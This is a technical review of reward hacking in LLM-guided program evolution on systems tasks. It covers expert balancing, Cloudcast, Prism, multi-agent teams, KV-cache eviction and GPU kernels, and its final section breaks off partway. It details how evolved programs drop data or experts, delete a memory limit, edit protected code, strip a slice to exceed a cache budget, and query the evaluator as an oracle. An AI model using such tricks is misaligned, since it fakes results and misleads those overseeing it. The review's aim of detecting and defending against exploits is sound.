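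The study's introduction credits OpenEvolve with the winning program, but its detailed case study credits ShinkaEvolve. The table of results gives the human baseline a score of 0.127, although with equal weights a balance of 0.66 would contribute 0.33 on its own. The table must therefore use a different scale, so it doesn't show how much the exploit would have gained.

### Earlier and later searches on the same task

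The team had already tried expert balancing in *Barbarians at the Gate* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, October 2025). They ran OpenEvolve for 300 iterations with two small Gemini 2.5 models and also found the zigzag pattern, in a program five times as fast as the laboratory's. The paper reports no exploit on this task. Its one example of reward hacking comes from software that detects failures in groups of AI agents, where some candidates skipped a stage of the evaluation.

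The October paper also argues that systems research suits automated search because correctness is easy to check, such as whether a load balancer schedules all its assigned tasks. The December study repeats the argument. That check does take only a line or two of code, but the researchers added the rule only after a program had exploited its absence.

Other groups have since adopted the task as a benchmark, with goals that a program can also meet by ignoring experts. The prompt in *SeaEvo* (2026) sets two goals, better balance and a faster algorithm, and neither requires every expert to have a copy. In *PACEvolve++*, Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026) score programs on speed and the highest load on any device. In the example above, ignoring seven experts cuts the highest load from 42 to 10, so this score also needs a check that every expert has a copy.

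A program can also drop experts by accident. In the Berkeley study, GEPA with GPT-5 produced a program that uses Hamilton's method, an 18th-century rule for dividing seats in the US Congress among the states. Each expert gets its proportional share of the slots, rounded down, and the leftover slots go to the experts with the largest remainders. With 12 slots for the eight experts in the example, the shares run from 4.8 down to 0.24, and the method gives the experts 5, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0 copies, so the expert with the smallest share gets none. GEPA's program avoids this because it uses the method only for uniform loads, where every share is at least 1 if there are enough slots. *ContextEvolve* (2026) describes another program that divides copies proportionally, with a minimum allocation.

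Most of the evolved programs that *SpecEvo* (2026) surveys for this task repeatedly give the next copy to the expert whose load per copy would fall the most. This is safe if every expert starts with one copy. A substantial minority instead search for a load threshold and give each expert enough copies to get below it. An expert with no recorded load is below any threshold even with no copies, so these programs need an explicit minimum number of copies.

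A possible warning sign appears in *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), where a single AI agent ran the whole search. Its score had stalled at about 0.21 for more than 120 turns because its program could remove a copy of an expert only if that expert had at least two. Letting the program temporarily remove an expert's last copy eventually raised the score to 0.23. The agent's notes also list requiring at least one copy per expert as a failed idea, because it "caused infeasible allocations".

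Every expert can have at least one copy if there are at least as many slots as experts, so the difficulty probably lay in how the program applied this minimum. In the 12-slot example, rounding each share to the nearest whole number gives 11 copies and leaves the two smallest experts with none. Raising both to one copy brings the total to 13, so the program has to take a copy from a larger expert. Li and colleagues describe the loss of the last copy as temporary, but it is unclear from either passage whether every expert has a copy in the final program. The output is therefore worth checking, although this is not a documented exploit.

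The clearest evidence that omission recurs comes from other tasks in the same benchmark. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, audited three systems tasks and two mathematical ones, but not expert balancing. They ran three optimisers with GPT-5 mini, 40 times each per task, for 200 iterations. On transaction scheduling, the top program scored 21,277 by scheduling only 3 of the 300 transactions, while the best program that scheduled all of them scored about 4,400. In 3 of the 120 runs on this task, the winning program skipped transactions. In the worst of these runs, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used the same exploit.

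On another task, which schedules requests to language models, the best program failed the coverage check in 22 of 120 runs, and some programs served only 2% of requests. The evaluation logs for this task recorded the success rate, so Oved and colleagues could exclude these programs without rerunning them. They found no such failures on the two mathematical tasks, whose evaluators validate the output. Failures also depended on the model. When they repeated transaction scheduling with Gemini 2.5 Flash, all 118 winning programs they checked scheduled every transaction. They recommend recording a coverage figure for each candidate during the search, which would have made their reruns unnecessary.

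## Data transfer and model placement: what whole-file rewrites let the search remove

In the load-balancing exploit, a program left most of the experts out of its answer. Exploits in three other tasks in the Berkeley study also worked by leaving something out. One dropped part of the data, another dropped a memory limit, and the third dropped an agent whose job was to check the other agents. Cheng and colleagues attribute the data and memory-limit exploits to whole-file rewrites, and conclude that optimisers should normally make diff edits instead.

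### Copying data between clouds

Large organisations often need the same data in several regions and cloud providers. Providers charge an egress fee for data that leaves a region, and the fee depends heavily on the destination. The task is named after *Cloudcast* (2024), a system that uses prices and network speeds to find the cheapest set of routes within a time limit. Its developers report costs 61.5% lower than those of academic and commercial alternatives.

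Liu, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Automating Algorithm Discovery*, explain the version that the Berkeley team gave to the optimisers. The program receives a source region, a list of destinations and a map of the network with a price for each link. The data comes in partitions that can travel separately, and the program returns a set of routes for each one. The evaluator discards routes that take too long and scores the rest only by their egress cost,

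cost(*P*) = Σₛ ⟨cost, *P*ₛ⟩,

where *P*ₛ is the set of links that carry partition *s* and the bracket adds up the charges on those links.

The seed program sends a separate full copy from the source to every destination. GEPA, with GPT-5, found a program that sends the data once to a cheap region and copies it onwards from there, which saved 31.1% on average. This result is close to that of the human-designed algorithm but no better. In the study's main comparison, the human design costs 626, and the best average among the six optimiser-model combinations is 690.

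### Partitions that never left

Cheng and colleagues report that when the optimiser could rewrite the whole file, the model left out the broadcast of some data partitions and cut the cost by 90%. It was only supposed to improve a function called `find_path()`. The cost formula has no term for the data that arrives, so a partition without a route adds nothing to the total. The time limit does not prevent this either, because a smaller transfer finishes sooner.

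In an invented example, a source has 100 GB of data in ten equal partitions, and three regions of another cloud need all of it. Sending a gigabyte from the source to any of these regions costs $0.09, and sending it between two of the regions costs $0.02.

| Program | Cost | Saving | Deliveries made, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate copy to each region | $27.00 | – | 30 |
| One copy to the first region, which passes it on to the others | $13.00 | 52% | 30 |
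| The same, without the last partition | $11.70 | 57% | 27 |
| Separate copies of the first partition only | $2.70 | 90% | 3 |
| No routes at all | $0.00 | 100% | 0 |

The delivery invariant requires the links assigned to each partition to contain an unbroken path from the source to every destination. The last three programs violate it. *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel, 2026) uses a later version of the task that includes this rule in the model's instructions. The model may not follow the rule, so the evaluator still has to check the routes.

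The evaluator also has to check the program's output against its own records. In the later version, the program returns an object that includes a list of destinations and the number of partitions. If the evaluator relied on these values, a program could set the number of partitions to one, deliver that one and pass. The object can also hold data about each link, so the evaluator should look up the prices itself.

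The paper reports only that the Berkeley program left out "some" partitions, but it probably left out most of them. Even with routes 31% cheaper than the seed's, it would have to leave out about 85% of the data to save 90%, unless it mainly skipped the expensive destinations. A saving that large is easy to notice when the best human design is known. The third program in the table is more dangerous, because an improvement from 52% to 57% looks like ordinary progress.

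Tests that look for crashes would miss all of these programs. *AIChilles* (2026) searches AI-evolved programs, including Cloudcast programs, for hidden weaknesses. One of its simpler prompts defines a correctness bug as a crash, an exception or a timeout on an input that the original program handles. A program can leave data behind without causing any of these.

### A memory limit that disappeared

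The Prism task is to place several language models on a shared group of GPUs. Each model's weights take up a fixed amount of memory. The memory left over holds the KV cache, where the models store intermediate results for the text they are processing. The task measures how crowded each GPU is:

pressure = request rate / memory left for the KV cache.

The search aims to minimise the highest pressure on any GPU. Requests for models with stricter response targets count for more. The seed program puts each model on the first GPU with enough room. The best evolved program then moves or swaps models as long as this lowers the highest pressure. All six combinations of optimiser and model reached an average score between 26.16 and 26.26, compared with 21.89 for the published algorithm.

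The exploit appeared when OpenEvolve was allowed to rewrite the whole file. As Cheng and colleagues describe it, it worked as follows.

1. The original program had a variable that stored the GPU memory limit.
2. The model wrote the program again without that variable.
3. When the new program ran and needed the limit, the missing variable caused an error.
4. The program caught the error and carried on, so it placed the models without applying the limit.

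Deleting the variable would normally have crashed the program, so the exploit also needed code that caught the error. The paper doesn't say whether the model added that code in the same rewrite. The code may have started as an ordinary precaution, since the study notes that GPT-5 tends to write a lot of code for unusual cases. Code that catches every error can hide a missing safeguard as easily as a harmless fault.

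The paper also doesn't explain why ignoring the limit improved the score. The formula may give an overfull GPU a misleadingly low pressure. Suppose two GPUs with 80 GB each must serve three models. Model A needs 50 GB and gets 10 requests a second, B needs 40 GB and gets 10, and C needs 20 GB and gets 5. The best valid placement puts A on one GPU and B and C on the other, where the pressure is 15/20, or 0.75. An invalid placement puts A and B together, which takes 90 GB, so the memory left over is −10 GB and the pressure is −2. The highest pressure is then on C's GPU, at 5/60, or about 0.08. An evaluator that only applied the formula would rank this impossible placement far above the best valid one.

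To prevent this, the evaluator can keep its own copy of the memory limit, add up the weights on each GPU and reject any placement that exceeds the limit. It should also check that every model is assigned to a GPU, because leaving out a busy model lowers the pressure too.

### A software team without its checker

In the multi-agent task, the program being optimised is itself a team of LLM agents that write software together. The seed is about 400 lines of code adapted from MetaGPT, a framework in which each agent has a fixed role. After a run, another LLM reads the log and counts failures, such as agents that repeat steps, lose track of the context or declare success too early. The score is

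1 / (1 + number of failures).

The team ran the search in three configurations, which differed in what the search could change. They then measured how often the resulting agents succeeded on a set of programming tasks.

| What the search could change | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing (seed program) | 40% |
| Agent definitions and communication | 47% |
| Verification and communication flows | 53% |
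| Number and types of agents | 30% |

In the last configuration, the search removed the agent that verified the others' work. The score penalised verification failures, so a team could avoid that penalty by not verifying anything. If four of a team's seven failures were verification failures, removing the verifier would double the team's score from 0.125 to 0.25, even if the software got worse.

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) warn of the same exploit in a post about this task. Their search raised the score from 0.136 to 0.50 in 46 iterations, reducing failures from more than six per run to about one. But they found that without strict guardrails, such as requiring agents to give evidence for their claims, the search deletes the agents that report failures.

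The main text of the Berkeley study mentions only that some candidates on this task "bypassed one stage of the evaluation pipeline", which may be the same incident. In either case, the success rate served as a held-out test, and it fell when the failure count alone would have looked like an improvement.

This exploit came from letting the search change the make-up of the team and has little to do with the form of the edits. Cheng and colleagues cite it as a reason to choose carefully which parts of a program the search may change. The configuration that could add new verification flows did best, so more freedom was not always worse. Each configuration has only one success rate, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference is chance.

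### Two claims about diff edits

Cheng and colleagues write that whole-file rewrites make reward hacking significantly more frequent and more subtle than diff edits do. They attribute this to where the edits fall and how large they are.

They argue that diff edits leave the code outside the editable region unchanged, so no child program can lose a memory limit placed there. They call this "correctness by construction" because the search can't produce certain violations, which leaves fewer for the evaluator to catch.

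They argue that a cap on the number of changed lines keeps each child close to its parent, and they compare the cap to the KL penalties used in reinforcement learning.

These two restrictions stop different edits. The table applies them separately to four invented edits, with a cap of 20 lines.

| Edit | Lines changed | Does a fixed region stop it? | Does the cap stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the memory limit, which is outside the region | 1 | yes | no |
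| Set a higher limit inside the placement function | 1 | no | no |
| Send only the first partition, in a loop inside the region | 1 | no | no |
| Replace separate copies with a shared route, inside the region | 60 | no | yes |

The cap blocks only the legitimate edit, so the Prism and Cloudcast exploits support the argument about location but not the one about size.

Even the protection that a fixed region gives depends on where its boundary is. The paper says that the memory limit "can be" outside the region, but the code that compares a model's size with the limit is probably part of the placement function, which the search has to be free to change. If a diff edit deletes that comparison, the limit stays in the file but has no effect.

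The same problem arises in Cloudcast. If fixed code loops over the partitions and calls `find_path()` for each one, the model can't skip a partition, although it might still return an empty route. But elsewhere the same paper names `search_algorithm()` as the function to evolve. In the version that Sakarvadia and colleagues used, this function receives the number of partitions and builds all the routes itself, so the search may change the loop over the partitions, and a one-line diff can make it stop early.

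The optimiser also has to enforce the boundary, but *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) reports that OpenEvolve does not do so when it applies diffs.

### How well the study supports the comparison

Cheng and colleagues give no exploit rates for either type of edit, and they don't describe a set of runs that differed only in edit type. The appendix doesn't provide these either, but it lists the settings for each optimiser. OpenEvolve used diff edits, with whole-file rewrites switched off. The Prism exploit came from whole-file rewrites on OpenEvolve, so it apparently happened in other runs, whose number and settings the paper doesn't report.

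ShinkaEvolve was set to use 60% diff edits, 30% whole-file rewrites and 10% combinations of existing programs. But comparing its exploits with OpenEvolve's would not isolate the effect of rewrites, because only ShinkaEvolve has a correctness check. The published scores show no sign of the Cloudcast exploit. Every average cost is above the human design's 626, and a 90% cut would have brought the cost far below that. The researchers had probably corrected the evaluator or excluded the exploit before reporting these scores.

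Three runs per combination would also be too few to compare exploit rates. Oved and colleagues found an exploit rate of about 18% on request scheduling. At that rate, three runs would include no exploits 54% of the time.

Pelleriti and colleagues analysed 121 runs of four optimisers with five LLMs, and varied whether the LLM wrote a diff or the whole program. A study of that size could settle the question if it also checked the best programs from each run against the same invariants.

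A rewrite can remove code that a properly enforced diff edit can't touch, and at least one documented exploit did this. The broader claim that rewrites lead to more reward hacking overall is less well supported, because it rests on experienced users' observations without published numbers. A search confined to diffs might find a different exploit inside the editable region about as often.

### What the restriction costs

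On Cloudcast, the large savings come from replacing a program's whole approach, which diff edits make harder. In *Meta-Reflective Evolution Effectively Improves Production AI Systems* (2026), an optimiser called CoCoEvolve reduced the cost from 974 to about 618, slightly below the human design. Its best program tries six kinds of routing tree, which required substantially rewriting the seed's search procedure. Pelleriti and colleagues similarly found that changes of architecture were among the edits most likely to improve a program, although most of the search effort went into adjusting numerical settings and other small refinements.

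The Berkeley results on this point are mixed. On Cloudcast, where lower scores are better, OpenEvolve averaged 927 using only diffs with GPT-5, well behind GEPA's 690. With Gemini 3 Pro, it had the best average of the three optimisers, at 708. On another task, repairing faulty measurements from network routers, OpenEvolve's program had 174 lines and GEPA's had 868. Cheng and colleagues credit OpenEvolve's diff edits with producing simpler code that coped better with noisy data. The optimisers differ in many other ways, so these results don't isolate the effect of diff edits.

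*LEVI* (2026) has an optional diff mode because rewriting a large program in full is wasteful. It prompts the model to keep edits to at most 5 to 20 lines per block, but allows several blocks.

Cheng and colleagues recommend starting with diff edits and allowing rewrites selectively, when the search needs more structural variety. Before allowing rewrites, the user should remove any code from the program that the search doesn't need to change. In Prism, this could mean moving the memory limit into a file that belongs to the evaluator, so that a model can't leave the limit out when it rewrites the placement program.

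This advice may be more useful than the choice between diffs and rewrites, because it protects the fixed code with either. It can also make the search more efficient. When the Cloudcast prompt included the simulator's internal code, the model wasted iterations on irrelevant details. The researchers therefore suggest showing the model only the function to improve and a few helper functions, such as one that supplies the prices.

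### A program that used the evaluator as an oracle

Moving code out of a file keeps the search from editing it, but a program may still be able to reach that code when it runs. Sakarvadia and colleagues, who compared methods of LLM-driven search on five tasks, found such a case when they inspected some of the Cloudcast programs by hand. Some of those written by Gemini 3.5 Flash did not work out routes from the information they received. One looked for the evaluator's functions in the running software and tried to use them as an oracle, scoring different plans so that it could return the best one.

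A program that calls the evaluator is of little use outside the test, because a company that wants to copy its data has no evaluator to call.

Comparing plans by cost is legitimate in itself. CoCoEvolve's best program also does this, but it calculates the costs with its own copy of the simulator's cost model, so it could do the same for a real transfer if that model is accurate. CoCoEvolve also tested draft programs on the real evaluator during the search, which is a legitimate use of an evaluator. The difference is that its finished program can choose a plan without one.

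In Sakarvadia and colleagues' version of the task, the score is 1/(1 + cost in dollars). The best genuine programs scored at most about 0.01, a cost of about $99. Programs that hacked the reward typically scored above 0.015, a cost of less than $66. The researchers therefore discarded every Cloudcast program that scored above 0.015.

Access to an oracle doesn't fully explain this gap. An oracle helps a program choose among plans, but if the chosen plan delivers all the data at the stated price, the saving is real, and a genuine program could in principle find the same plan. The cost was one third below that of every genuine program, which suggests that the evaluator may also have accepted plans it should have rejected, such as incomplete ones. The paper doesn't describe the winning plans, so it's also possible that the genuine programs missed much cheaper routes.

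### What a score ceiling would do to a breakthrough

A filter like this can't distinguish an exploit from a real breakthrough, because it discards any program that scores more than 1.5 times as high as the best genuine ones, meaning one that costs about a third less.

The same rule would have rejected an earlier advance on this problem. *Cloudcast* reported a 61.5% saving over earlier systems, which would have raised the score by a factor of about 2.6. GEPA's 31.1% saving over separate copies would have just passed, since it would have raised the score by a factor of about 1.45.

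The filter also misses smaller exploits. By leaving out 30% of the data, a program could cut the cost of a $99 plan to about $69 and score 0.014, which is below the cut-off. And because the researchers applied the filter after the search, an exploit could probably still serve as a parent during it and use up part of the budget.

The filter is defensible for their purpose, which was to compare search methods. They had looked at programs by hand before choosing the cut-off, and losing one brilliant program would hardly have changed their conclusions. But for someone searching for a better algorithm, the programs above the ceiling include everything they hope to find, so an unusually high score should lead them to inspect the program. A real breakthrough would hold up when they check that every partition arrives, recalculate the cost independently and rerun the program without access to the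 evaluator.

An evaluator can also check for the trick itself. *SWE-fficiency* (2025), a benchmark in which language models speed up real software, rejects any edit that adds code for finding out which function called the program, on the grounds that a genuine speed-up never needs this information. Such a rule would probably have caught the Cloudcast program whatever its score, but it covers only one known trick, like the lists of forbidden edits in program repair. A more general solution is to run each candidate in an isolated process that receives the network map and returns only the routes, so that the candidate cannot access the evaluator's functions.

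## Cache eviction: a one-line exploit and an edit boundary nobody enforced

In Prism, a memory limit disappeared when the model rewrote a whole file, but a diff edit can remove a limit by changing far less text. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes three OpenEvolve runs in which deleting five characters from one line let a program get around its memory budget. In one run, that line was outside the region the search was supposed to be able to edit.

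### Choosing which tokens to keep

The KV cache, which had to fit into the spare GPU memory in Prism, holds numbers called keys and values for every token in the prompt, so it grows with the prompt's length. The model reads these numbers each time it generates a new token. In one configuration that Poudel and colleagues describe, the cache for an 8,192-token prompt takes up about 4 GB, and discarding three quarters of the entries reduces this to about 1 GB.

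An eviction policy decides which entries to discard once the model has read the prompt. Most human-designed policies rank tokens by a single statistic, such as how much weight the last part of the prompt gives them. Poudel and colleagues built CacheCraft, which uses OpenEvolve to search for better policies. Each candidate is a short Python module with two functions. `score_tokens` rates the importance of each token, and `select_tokens_to_keep` returns the positions of the tokens that stay in the cache. Their number should equal the budget

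*k* = ⌊*L*(1 − *r*)⌋,

where *L* is the length of the prompt and *r* is the share to discard. With 4,096 tokens and *r* = 0.88, the policy may keep 491.

The evaluator applies the policy to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and tests how well the model still answers questions from RULER, a benchmark of 13 tasks such as finding a planted fact in a long text. A candidate first faces a small sample of the questions. If it averages at least 45 out of 100, it goes on to a larger sample, and its final score is

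0.25 *S*₁ + 0.75 *S*₂,

where *S*₁ and *S*₂ are its averages on the two samples.

This score has no term for memory use because the budget was meant to fix that in advance. With its full cache, the model averages 95.7, which is about the most any policy could score. A program can therefore get close to the maximum by ignoring the budget.

The best legitimate policy, FRC, adds up three measures of attention, which is the weight the model gives one token when it processes another. FRC scored 84.6 at *r* = 0.88, while no existing method in the same comparison scored above 70.6. The final search contributed little to FRC's performance. At the milder setting of *r* = 0.83, the researchers' seed program already scored about 91.2, and evolution added about 0.2.

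### Five characters

Poudel and colleagues also ran four searches of 500 iterations from a much weaker seed, to see whether OpenEvolve could find FRC's three measures by itself. It didn't, but two of the runs each produced a policy that scored 95.6. That was suspiciously close to the 95.7 of a model with its full cache, so the researchers checked which tokens the two policies kept and found that both kept all of them.

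The model had changed the first of these lines into the second:

```
return np.argpartition(scores, -k)[-k:]
return np.argpartition(scores, -k)
```

The function `np.argpartition` rearranges the token positions so that those of the *k* highest scores come last, but it doesn't remove any. The slice `[-k:]` then keeps only the last *k*. Suppose six tokens have scores of 0.9, 0.1, 0.4, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.3, and the budget *k* is two. The function moves the positions of 0.9 and 0.8 to the end, and the slice returns those two. Without the slice, the program returns all six positions.

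The shortened line runs without an error and returns real positions. The code that shrinks the cache did not check that the policy stayed within the budget, so it kept every entry. More test questions would not have exposed the exploit, because a model with a full cache does answer that well.

When Poudel and colleagues restored the slice and tested both policies at *r* = 0.88, one scored 68.2 and the other 27.0. The first had appeared to beat FRC by 11 points, but with the slice restored it scored slightly below ChunkKV, an existing method, at 69.2.

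No workable edit-size limit would have blocked this change, because putting the slice back takes the same five characters and would have been blocked too. OpenEvolve made the change through a diff edit, which Cheng and colleagues recommend as the safer form. The selection function seems to have been inside the editable region in these runs, so even a well-enforced boundary would have allowed the edit.

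### The same exploit in protected code

The researchers started three longer runs of 1,500 iterations each, with only the scoring formula open to editing. The selection function, `select_tokens_to_keep`, was off limits. It sat outside the EVOLVE-BLOCK markers, and a comment in the file explained this. Two runs stalled before saving any results, and one finished.

At iteration 1073, the best program in that run was a legitimate policy. It used the same three measures as FRC with different weights, and its averages of 90.51 and 90.70 on the two samples gave it a score of 90.65. At iteration 1264, a program with averages of 96.06 and 95.61 took the lead with a score of 95.72. Its rewritten selection function was again missing the slice.

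The new leader came from a different line of descent and displaced the legitimate program. In this run, OpenEvolve chose parents by a mix of 70% score and 30% recency, so a new program with an inflated score had an advantage on both counts. Stopping the run at iteration 1,200 would not have revealed this exploit.

Earlier in the run, another edit had also changed code outside the editable region. On one of the 12 islands, it cut the data structure that passes information to the policy from 22 fields to 5. Poudel and colleagues don't report how this affected the score. The edit may not have been an exploit, but it would have left later programs in that line with less information unless another edit restored the missing fields.

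The researchers report the program from iteration 1073 as the result of the run and treat the score from iteration 1264 as a measurement error. That is reasonable, since the later program doesn't compress anything, but the result is weaker evidence because they chose the program after seeing how the run ended and have only one completed run. They acknowledge that they can't tell whether the search would find such a policy reliably or got lucky with one line of descent. That line also left the protected code intact only by accident.

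It is unclear whether the evaluator already counted the kept tokens during this run. One appendix lists an exact count among the run's rules, but a working check would have rejected the program from iteration 1264. According to another passage, the long runs came before the four short ones, which would explain why the exploit could succeed in both.

### Why the markers had no effect

Poudel and colleagues had assumed that OpenEvolve would treat the markers as binding. They found two gaps that made the boundary "documentary only".

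The first is in the prompt. OpenEvolve's default template includes the format for a diff edit and an instruction to suggest improvements to the program, but doesn't mention the markers. The second is in `apply_diff`, the function that carries out the edit. It finds the passage to be replaced and inserts the new text without checking whether the passage is inside the editable region.

The second gap is more serious because a prompt cannot force the model to stay inside the region. The prompt included the whole parent program, with its markers and comment, so the model already had some warning. According to another appendix, the prompt also included a request to change the EVOLVE-BLOCK region, which contradicts the account of the first gap. If that description is right, the model did not follow a direct instruction.

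The same problem occurred in another project. Harshith35's bug report *Candidate evaluation issue* describes using OpenEvolve to repair a Java test file and finding that the model also changed code outside the markers. That run lasted only three iterations.

Both cases involved fairly small Qwen models, and Poudel and colleagues had switched off their model's reasoning to save time. They suggest that a stronger reasoning model would be more likely to stay within an unenforced edit boundary, but they didn't test this. Even a model that rarely edits outside the region is likely to do so at some point in 1,500 iterations.

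Other researchers still rely on the markers. In *Toward Self-Evolving Geospatial Algorithms* (2026), an LLM automatically places them around the code that divides a map into regions, leaving the code that loads the data and computes the metrics outside. The paper credits this placement with making it safe to evolve the algorithm, which is true only if the optimiser checks where edits fall.

### Counting the tokens that stay

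Poudel and colleagues repaired the evaluator by making it check output invariants at every stage of testing. A policy that selects individual tokens must now return exactly *k* positions, with no duplicates and none outside the prompt. A program that returns all 4,096 positions when the budget is 491 fails, wherever in the code the edit was made.

The evaluator treats a program that breaks the budget as invalid and gives it no score. If it had subtracted 5 points instead, the program from iteration 1264 would have dropped from 95.72 to 90.72 and still beaten the legitimate program's 90.65.

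An exact count doesn't suit every legitimate policy, however. FRC, the best policy in the study, keeps or discards whole chunks of 20 tokens. A prompt of 4,096 tokens has 205 chunks, and at *r* = 0.88 FRC keeps 24 of them, or at most 480 tokens. A rule requiring exactly 491 tokens would therefore reject it.

Poudel and colleagues therefore use a looser rule for policies of this kind. A policy must return at least one position, the positions must be unique and within the prompt, and every prompt in a batch must keep the same number. The code that selects the chunks determines that number. If the search can edit this code, the exploit is possible again, because a policy that returns every position meets all these conditions.

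The researchers also propose a check for policies that keep the whole cache, but it would miss a policy that keeps 90% of it. An upper limit, such as the budget plus one chunk, would catch both and still allow FRC. The evaluator could also measure the cache after compression instead of counting the positions that the policy returns, so that it checks the memory the policy was supposed to save.

### Two ways to enforce a boundary

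Output invariants protect the program's result but not the rest of the file. A program that has lost 17 of its 22 data fields can still return exactly 491 positions. To protect those fields, the optimiser has to enforce the edit boundary itself.

One way to enforce an edit boundary is to check the protected text after each edit, as Lange and colleagues do in ShinkaEvolve. If an edit is rejected, the system skips evaluation and calls the model again with feedback on the error. Google's AlphaEvolve service makes edits to protected code less likely by showing the model only the editable block by default, according to Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference*.

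Poudel and colleagues propose a similar repair for OpenEvolve. They would add about ten lines to `apply_diff` to reject an edit if the first match for its search passage is outside the editable region, and a sentence to the prompt warning the model that such edits will be discarded. The check should cover the whole passage, because a passage that starts inside the region could run past the end marker into protected code. Comparing the protected text before and after the edit avoids this problem.

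The program may not use a protected function even if its text is unchanged. In Python, a second function with the same name replaces the first. If the editable region comes after the protected `select_tokens_to_keep`, the model can define another function with that name there, and the program will use the new one.

The other way is to let the model edit anything and have the evaluator supply the protected parts when the program runs. *Progress over Points* (Jin, Hendryx and Nath, 2025) does this in a modified version of OpenEvolve. Its task is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a validation loss of 3.28 as quickly as possible on eight GPUs. Validation loss falls as this small model gets better at predicting text it wasn't trained on.

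The search ranks training programs by

average time per training step × validation loss,

and lower is better. A program could get a perfect 0 by replacing the loss function with one that always returns zero. The evaluator therefore overrides the program's loss function with its own. It also sets the training data, the validation data and the length of the validation sequences, whatever the program specifies. In addition, it prevents changes to the masks that control which tokens the model may use for a prediction.

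The search still found real improvements under these restrictions. After about 900 programs, it had reduced the training time from 175.2 to 172.7 seconds, mainly by storing some large matrices at lower precision. But Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their method rules out any improvement that depends on a better loss function. They suggest that future versions could check whether a new loss function is equivalent to the original, instead of always replacing it. They don't report how many exploits the overrides prevented, so the result doesn't show how much the restrictions help.

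In CacheCraft, the evaluator could inject the selection function and the data structure after loading the program. The table compares this defence with the other two.

| Edit | Compare protected text | Inject protected parts | Count kept tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the slice from the protected selection function | stops it | stops it | stops it |
| Cut the protected data structure from 22 fields to 5 | stops it | stops it | misses it |
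| Define a second selection function, without the slice, in the editable region | misses it | stops it | stops it |

As in Cloudcast, the candidate should run in a separate process, because it might otherwise be able to overwrite the injected function.

Keeping the selection function fixed would have reduced performance very little on this task. Poudel and colleagues tested FRC's scoring formula with two ways of selecting tokens, and it scored 84.6 with whole chunks and 84.7 with individual tokens. When they selected individual tokens but used an early scoring formula, the score dropped to 17.4. Nearly all of the possible improvement was in the scoring formula, while all three exploits were in the selection function. The researchers learned this only by testing the finished policy, so it would have been harder to know at the start where to draw the boundary.

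### OpenEvolve since then

OpenEvolve's documentation still leaves the edit boundary largely to the prompt. The Python Package Index page for release 0.4.0, from September 2026, advises users to list in the system message, the standing instructions sent with every request, what the model must not change. It doesn't mention any check that an edit stays inside the markers. The version numbers don't show whether the gap remains, because Poudel and colleagues give theirs as 0.5.1, which is higher than that of the September release.

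The release does offer an optional `admit` function that lets users reject a candidate before it joins the population. A user could write one that rejects any program whose protected code differs from the original. This would keep the program from becoming a parent, although OpenEvolve would apparently have evaluated it already. Before a long run, users can also test their own installation by giving `apply_diff` a harmless edit to a line outside the markers and checking whether the line changes.

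## GPU kernels: measured rates of exploitation and their growth with longer search

Most of the exploits described so far broke a rule that an evaluator could have checked, such as delivering every data partition or staying within a memory budget. A search for faster GPU kernels can fail less visibly, by producing a program that does all the work in the tests and returns the right answers but is fast only on those tests. Several research groups have counted how often this happens, and researchers at Weco AI have measured how that changes as a search goes on.

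### What a GPU kernel is and why its speed is easy to exploit

A GPU kernel is a small program that a graphics processor runs in thousands of parallel threads, each of which typically computes one element of the result. AI models spend most of their computing time in kernels that multiply matrices, normalise numbers or compute attention, so faster kernels make models cheaper to run. Writing a good kernel takes detailed knowledge of the hardware. Younesian, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentKernelArena*, a benchmark from the chipmaker AMD, call this skill a critical bottleneck for AI systems.

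A typical evaluator compiles the candidate kernel, runs it on a few configurations (input sizes and parameter values), compares its output with a reference and measures the running time. Users want a kernel that is fast and correct on every configuration they will need, but the score may cover only three.

A degenerate solution can pass even when its output is checked against a reference. In KernelBench, a widely used benchmark, models replace parts of the machine-learning library PyTorch with custom kernels. At 32-bit precision, the benchmark tolerates an absolute error of about 0.0001. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) reports that the largest correct value on one task is about 0.000004, so a kernel that returns only zeros passes. Such exploits appeared in ordinary sampling from a model, before any search had selected for speed.

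The timing can be just as weak. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) describes an evaluator that timed a kernel repeatedly on the same input, so the kernel could store its answer on the first run and return the copy on later runs.

An evaluator can prevent both exploits by using a relative tolerance and fresh inputs for every run. Specialisation is harder to deal with, because good programmers specialise kernels too. A library may contain one kernel for multiplying two large square matrices and another for multiplying a single row by a matrix, because the fastest method is different for each. Specialisation becomes reward hacking when the kernel is fast only on the configurations that the evaluator times.

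### A search with a hidden test at the end

In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) measured how often searches go wrong in this way, using three frontier models (Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) on 22 tasks in Metal, Apple's language for GPU programs. Ten tasks came from scientific computing and twelve from cryptography, mostly zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it.

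The search keeps only one program at a time.

1. The model receives the task description, the best kernel so far and the results of the previous attempt, and writes a new kernel.
2. The evaluator runs the new kernel on three configurations and checks the output. On the cryptographic tasks, every bit must match.
3. The new kernel replaces the old one only if it scores higher.
4. After 10 to 15 rounds, the evaluator runs the final kernel once on a held-out configuration that it has not used before.

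The score is the geometric mean

*S* = (*f*₁ · *f*₂ · *f*₃)^(1/3),

where each *f* is the kernel's speed on one configuration as a fraction of what the hardware could sustain. A wrong output on any configuration makes the score zero. The prompt disclosed this formula but did not ask the models to game it. The task descriptions also required kernels to read parameters at run time and work for any value.

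Of the 65 completed runs, 53 ended with a kernel at least 5% faster than the seed on the test configurations. On the held-out configuration, 16 of these 53 kernels (30%) failed to beat the seed by 5%, and two of the 16 gave wrong output.

### What went wrong in the 16 failures

Gallego had an LLM auditor grade each failure under fixed rules. The auditor had to cite specific code or measurements for every grade. The speeds in the table are multiples of the seed's speed.

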